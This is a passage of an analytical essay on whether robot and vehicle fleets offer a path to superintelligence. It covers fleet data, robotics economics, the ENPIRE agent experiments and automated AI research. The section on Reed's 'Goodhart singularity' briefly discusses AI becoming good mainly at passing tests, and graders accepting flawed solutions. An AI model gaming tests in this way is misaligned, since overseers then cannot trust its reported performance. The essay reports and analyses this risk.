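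The Japanese investment group SoftBank is more explicit about superintelligence. In October 2025 it agreed to buy the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss engineering company, for $5.375 billion. In *Acquisition of ABB Ltd’s Robotics Business* (2025), SoftBank gives its mission as realizing "artificial super intelligence" (ASI) and expects the purchase to "drive progress and growth toward the realization of ASI". It doesn't explain how factory robots would contribute. Its chairman, Masayoshi Son, wants to "fuse" superintelligence with robotics, which would be possible even if the superintelligence came from a language model. SoftBank has also invested heavily in language models, leading OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025.

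PYMNTS's *Physical AI May Be the Path to AGI, Experts Say* presents the general idea that machines acting in the physical world may be on a more direct path to AGI than software in a data centre. Among researchers, Pathak comes closest to this view. SoftBank is an investor in his company, Skild AI. Goldberg also wants robots to learn while they work, but he argues only that this will produce better robots. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 also directs AI research towards robots. Its aim is economic growth, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

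### How many hours the machines run

Vehicles already run for far more hours than any robotics company has recorded. Tesla Mag's *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct* (2026) gives 1.74 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the software that drives a Tesla while a person watches the road. Tesla's robotaxis had covered nearly two million miles with no supervisor by the end of September, eight times as many as three months earlier. Waymo, Google's sister company, reported nearly 200 million driverless miles in February 2026.

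Factories have even more machines, with five million industrial robots in use at the end of 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That is more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. Humanoid robots are still rare. About 7,000 were sold to businesses and research institutions in 2025, but Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 of its Optimus robots practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy.

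The table converts these figures into hours. It assumes that private cars average 50 kilometres an hour and taxis 32, and that robots run for 16 hours a day:

| Machines | Size | Estimated hours of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas using FSD in the EU | 160 million km | 3.2 million in total |
| Tesla's unsupervised robotaxis | 3.2 million km | 100,000 in total |
| Waymo's driverless taxis | 320 million km | 10 million in total |
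| Industrial robots | 5 million robots | 80 million a day |
| Optimus Academy (planned) | 10,000 to 20,000 robots | 160,000 to 320,000 a day |

Tesla owners in the EU have therefore driven with FSD for about six times as many hours as Generalist had recorded by April. Every 11 days, the world's industrial robots together run for 876 million hours, which equals Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap. If the number of hours were what mattered, that gap would already have closed.

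But very little of this operation produces useful recordings, especially in factories. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) uses a standard definition of an industrial robot: a reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes. A robot can meet this definition without a camera or any ability to learn. Many robots follow a fixed program. One that welds the same seam once a minute makes 960 nearly identical welds in a 16-hour day. A model would learn more from the occasional bad weld than from the good ones, but only if someone had recorded what caused it.

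The company that makes a robot doesn't automatically get the robot's recordings. ABB's customers own the robots they bought, and many would hesitate to share video from inside their factories. SoftBank's stated reasons for buying ABB's robotics business include ABB's brand, sales channels, expertise and customers, but not data.

### From driving to picking up a glass

Car makers are in a better position, because their vehicles have cameras and an internet connection, and meet new situations every day. But the cars upload only some of what they record. Tesla's software selects clips that might be informative, such as those in which the driver suddenly brakes or takes over.

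A driving model can learn from these clips much as the robot controllers described earlier learn. It receives the car's speed, the intended route and recent video from several cameras, and predicts how the driver steered and accelerated. Developers then test it in a simulator, where its mistakes can't hurt anyone, and may train it further there by rewarding safe, smooth driving.

Some of these simulators are learned from driving data. In 2023 the British company Wayve published GAIA-1, which it trained on 4,700 hours of driving in London. Wayve turned each video frame into tokens and combined them with written descriptions and with tokens for the car's speed and steering. The model learned to predict the tokens of the next frame, and a second network turned its predictions back into video. A user can enter a sharper turn and see a different street scene, so GAIA-1 is a world model in the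 roboticist's sense. It may still get the physics wrong, as other video models do.

Waymo took a different approach with the simulator it announced in February 2026. Although it has an enormous collection of driving data, it adapted Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world generator, to produce camera images and laser measurements of streets. Genie 3 had learned from a much wider range of video, so the simulator can show a taxi encountering a tornado or an elephant. Waymo's researchers had also built an experimental driving model, EMMA, on Gemini in 2024. In both cases, Waymo used general pretraining to improve driving. A fleet owner who hopes to reach general AI instead needs training on driving to improve a model's other abilities.

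No published experiment appears to have measured whether millions of hours of driving make a model better at handling objects, let alone at reasoning. Experiments with small robots suggest the benefit may be limited. Jonathan Yang and colleagues (2024) found that adding recordings of robots moving around improved the performance of a robot arm with a camera on its wrist. This makes sense, because the view from a gripper approaching a cup changes rather like the view from a vehicle approaching a building. Ria Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained one controller for arms, wheeled robots, walking robots and a small drone. It performed as well as controllers built for each type of machine, but the team found no significant benefit from combining the data.

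Driving data also contains little information about touch. A well-driven car touches only the road, whereas a robot washing dishes has to touch things constantly and control how hard it presses. A model trained on driving may learn how objects move and how people behave near traffic, but it will learn little about handling a wet glass.

Musk seems to agree that cars can't supply the data Optimus needs. He said on Tesla's earnings call in October that for Optimus the company lacks "this vast fleet of cars from which we can gather training data", according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. His remedy is the Academy, whose robots would take between seven and 15 years to reach Goldberg's target at the rates in the table, although they might learn enough much sooner. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in 2025 that the methods behind its driving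 simulator also worked for Optimus, but using the same methods on new data is easier than getting driving data to transfer to a robot.

### Do the machines pay for more machines?

A robot fleet can be useful even without providing useful data, if it earns enough money to buy that data. Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and earns $15,000 a year after the cost of power, repairs and supervision. If it lasts five years, it earns enough to buy two and a half new robots, so the fleet can grow without investors. If it wears out after 18 months, it hasn't earned enough to cover its replacement. Durability therefore matters as much as intelligence. These numbers are invented, and Tesla hasn't demonstrated anything close to them with Optimus.

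Tesla has started making Optimus robots at its car factory in Fremont, California, where a production line designed for a million robots a year has replaced the one for two older car models. The hands remain the hardest part to design. Musk expects the team to finish its work on reliability, service life, mechanical design and AI by the end of 2027, and told investors to expect slow growth at first. Deliveries to other companies should begin at the end of 2027, according to Teslarati.

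Tesla's other businesses pay for its robots. The company's revenue was flat at $28.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while its operating income fell by 56% as spending on AI and Optimus rose, according to *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026). Research and development alone cost $2.76 billion, 69% more than a year earlier, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026).

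Driving software is closer to covering its costs. Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026) gives the American price as $99 a month. If all 1.74 million subscribers paid that, Tesla would receive $517 million a quarter, less than a fifth of its research and development costs. The true figure is probably lower, because many customers bought the software outright years ago. But the software also helps Tesla sell cars, so subscription revenue understates its value.

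The robotaxi business is growing quickly from a small base. Tesla's Cybercab, designed for driverless rides, began carrying passengers in Austin in September, and the fleet there grew from fewer than 40 cars to more than 300 in about a month, according to The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows*. Regulators could still slow this growth. 苏 reports that the American road safety agency has sent Tesla 21 requests about how the company certified that the Cybercab meets federal standards.

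Established robot makers earn steadier but modest amounts. ABB's robotics business had revenue of $2.28 billion in 2024 and earned $313 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. At that rate, it would take about 128 years to earn the $40 billion OpenAI raised in a single funding round. There is even less evidence of demand for humanoid robots. Many buyers in 2025 wanted them to generate training data rather than do productive work, and carmakers were testing them in ones, tens or scores per plant, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Buying robots for training data moves money from AI investors to robot makers, but the argument depends on customers paying for the robots' work.

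All of this could change if robots become reliable. Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 1.2 million humanoids in 2030, which would be a large business. But a profitable fleet can still have a narrow range of experience, as Goldberg's parcel-sorting robots do. A company could also make money with either order of training, using the profits from a chatbot to buy robots or the profits from robots to train a chatbot.

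### Eight robot stations and their coding agents

The argument that robots could run experiments and build hardware has a small working example. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, including Goldberg, let AI coding agents research how to train robots. These agents are language models that can write and run programs. The researchers set up eight stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer and its own agent.

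In the first stage, people gave the agents a few minutes of recordings of successes and failures at a task, along with feedback on their work. The agents wrote programs to tell success from failure and to put everything back for the next attempt. For inserting a pin into a hole, the scoring program combined the camera's view of the pin, the height of the gripper and an estimate of the force on it. The researchers also limited the robots' movements so that the agents' mistakes wouldn't break anything.

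In the second stage, the agents worked without people. They read research papers, chose a training method, edited the code, ran it on the robots and studied recordings of the failures. Agents at different stations tried different ideas and copied whatever worked for the others. The robots' tasks included inserting pins into holes four millimetres wide, cutting a zip tie with scissors, pushing a T-shaped block into position and inserting graphics chips into a computer's motherboard. The last of these is a step in building the hardware that AI runs on.

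Xiao and colleagues report success rates of up to 99%, but a robot could try a task up to eight times and the attempt still counted as a success. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded only 44% of the time on each would reach

$$1-(1-0.44)^8\approx 0.99$$

In practice the attempts weren't independent, because the robot could see what had gone wrong. Recovering from mistakes is useful, but a 99% success rate would normally suggest that the robot rarely makes them. The reset programs also often moved the robot straight to the start of the hardest step, so that it spent its time practising that step.

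Physical work was still harder for the agents than simulated work. All three coding agents, which used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, learned to push the block in simulation when they wrote the robot's control rules themselves. Two of them failed with a real block, whose friction and movement varied between tries. Going from one robot station to eight cut the time for pushing the block from about five hours to two, and for inserting pins from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The gains were less than proportional because agents in the larger team spent more of their time reading each other's results, which left each robot idle for longer. The cost of running the language models also rose faster than the number of robots.

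Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls the results "suggestive at best". In *Import AI 463*, he considers the work a taste of how a superintelligence might use robots, but notes that the method suits only tasks that a program can score and reset. Resetting is easy when it means pulling a pin out of a hole, but much harder when it means putting a broken glass back together.

ENPIRE does not support the case for training on physical data first. The agents that planned the research were language models trained first on text, and they acquired the physical experience they needed for a task in hours. Older laboratory robots needed even less preparation. In 2020, Benjamin Burger and colleagues described a mobile robot that ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, while a statistical search program chose what to mix next. It found a catalyst mixture six times as active as the ones it started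 with. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks later connected GPT-5 to an automated biology laboratory, and reported in February 2026 that it had cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. People still prepared and loaded the chemicals.

Robots like these could greatly speed up research by a system that already thinks quickly. Suppose a project to develop a new material takes three months of thought and nine months of laboratory work. If AI reduced the thinking to a day, the project would still take nine months. Robots working around the clock might cut the laboratory work to three months, though they couldn't speed up a test that requires a battery to age.

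### Research inside the data centre

Many AI researchers expect progress to come first from automating AI research itself, which is mostly writing code and running it. Each improved model would help develop the next one, with no robots involved.

Whether this speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) discuss a simple condition. Let $R$ be all the research done so far and $S$ the quality of AI software, measured by how much a given number of computers can do with it. Suppose $S$ doubles $r$ times whenever $R$ doubles, so that $S$ is proportional to $R^r$. If AI does all the research, new research arrives at a rate proportional to $S$, and the proportional growth rate of $R$ is

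$$\frac{1}{R}\frac{dR}{dt}\propto R^{\,r-1}$$

By the time $R$ has increased tenfold, growth is 58% faster and still accelerating if $r=1.2$, but 37% slower if $r=0.8$. Estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of one. The formula also leaves out the computers needed to test new ideas, which may run short no matter how many AI researchers there are.

AI has already contributed to its own development in small ways. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Gemini, found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut the total training time by 1%. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on the company's internal research tasks between March and October 2026. That is rapid progress, but OpenAI chose and scored the tasks, and the agents failed at more than half of them. Research also involves deciding what to measure, as shown by the test designs that METR's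 staff found useless.

### The Goodhart singularity

Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that even fully automated AI research might produce AI that is good mainly at passing tests. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed starts from the claim that AI systems get good at what they can practise. Programming is easy to practise because the internet is full of finished code, and a computer can run it. For most other work, people have written descriptions and advice but left no record of each step. Reed's example is the card game Dominion, which Claude can write persuasive advice about but isn't very good at playing.

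Reed argues that even algorithms that need less data can't learn from data that doesn't exist. He also doubts that AI researchers could create the missing data in a simulator, because researchers who don't understand a task can't tell whether the simulator rewards the right thing. Even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on a popular test. In business, the data may not exist until someone offers a product, because customers don't know exactly what they want until they have a choice to make. Reed concludes that general superintelligence will require slow and expensive deployment throughout the economy.

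The best support for Reed is the gap, described in the previous section, between models' long time horizons on METR's tests and their much shorter ones on ordinary work. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against him, because the model worked out unfamiliar games by experimenting with them. If AI can learn new tasks that quickly, it may need only brief contact with each real problem. Reed considers this possibility and replies that developers can't perfect such a learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Astra's developers evidently didn't need real problems to make it good at puzzle games, but those games have clear rules, unlike an election campaign.

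AI can also learn about the physical world second-hand, starting from good experiments that people have already recorded. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out over several decades, and did no laboratory work itself. Reed's argument is much stronger where no such records exist.

Robots play only a small part in Reed's argument, however. His examples include raising money for a company, negotiating with an armed group and choosing between drone designs. An AI system could practise raising money through email and video calls. Reed expects contact with the world to come through computer use now and robotics later. A company with millions of office customers may therefore get more of the experience he has in mind than one with millions of welding robots.

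The two sides could also both be right about different kinds of work. Automated research might soon make AI superhuman at software and mathematics, while the need to run trials and build factories still slows progress in medicine and manufacturing. People would then disagree about whether to call such AI superintelligent.

### If a text-first system controls the robots

The companies with the boldest claims about robots may end up using a text-first system to run them, as Google DeepMind already does. Tesla has put Grok, a language model from Musk's company xAI, into the Cybercab, but it assists passengers and doesn't drive the car. The Standard reports that Tesla and SpaceX, which acquired xAI in 2026, have formed committees to discuss a merger.

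If a text-first system were in control, a fleet's recordings would still be valuable, but mostly for what text leaves out, and developers could add them late. That would favour a company with the right recordings over one with the most. Reed thinks organisations with detailed records of real work have more power over AI developers than they realise. A hospital or a glass factory might have the data a robot needs even if it has never built an AI model. Useful robots would still earn money, but their owners could rent the AI that controls them, and some of the profit would then go to its developer.

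The argument about experiments and construction would still hold. Robots might become more valuable as the AI improved, because physical work would increasingly limit its progress. The five million industrial robots could help a little without providing training data, since they are reprogrammable and a language model can write programs. But most are bolted to the floor in places designed for a single job, so they couldn't easily switch to building laboratories.

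It would no longer be true that a company with a large fleet will reach superintelligence first because of that fleet. The number of robots might instead determine how much a superintelligent system could do once it existed. If such a system emerged from software research before manufacturers had built many capable robots, it would have to rely on people to carry out most of its experiments.
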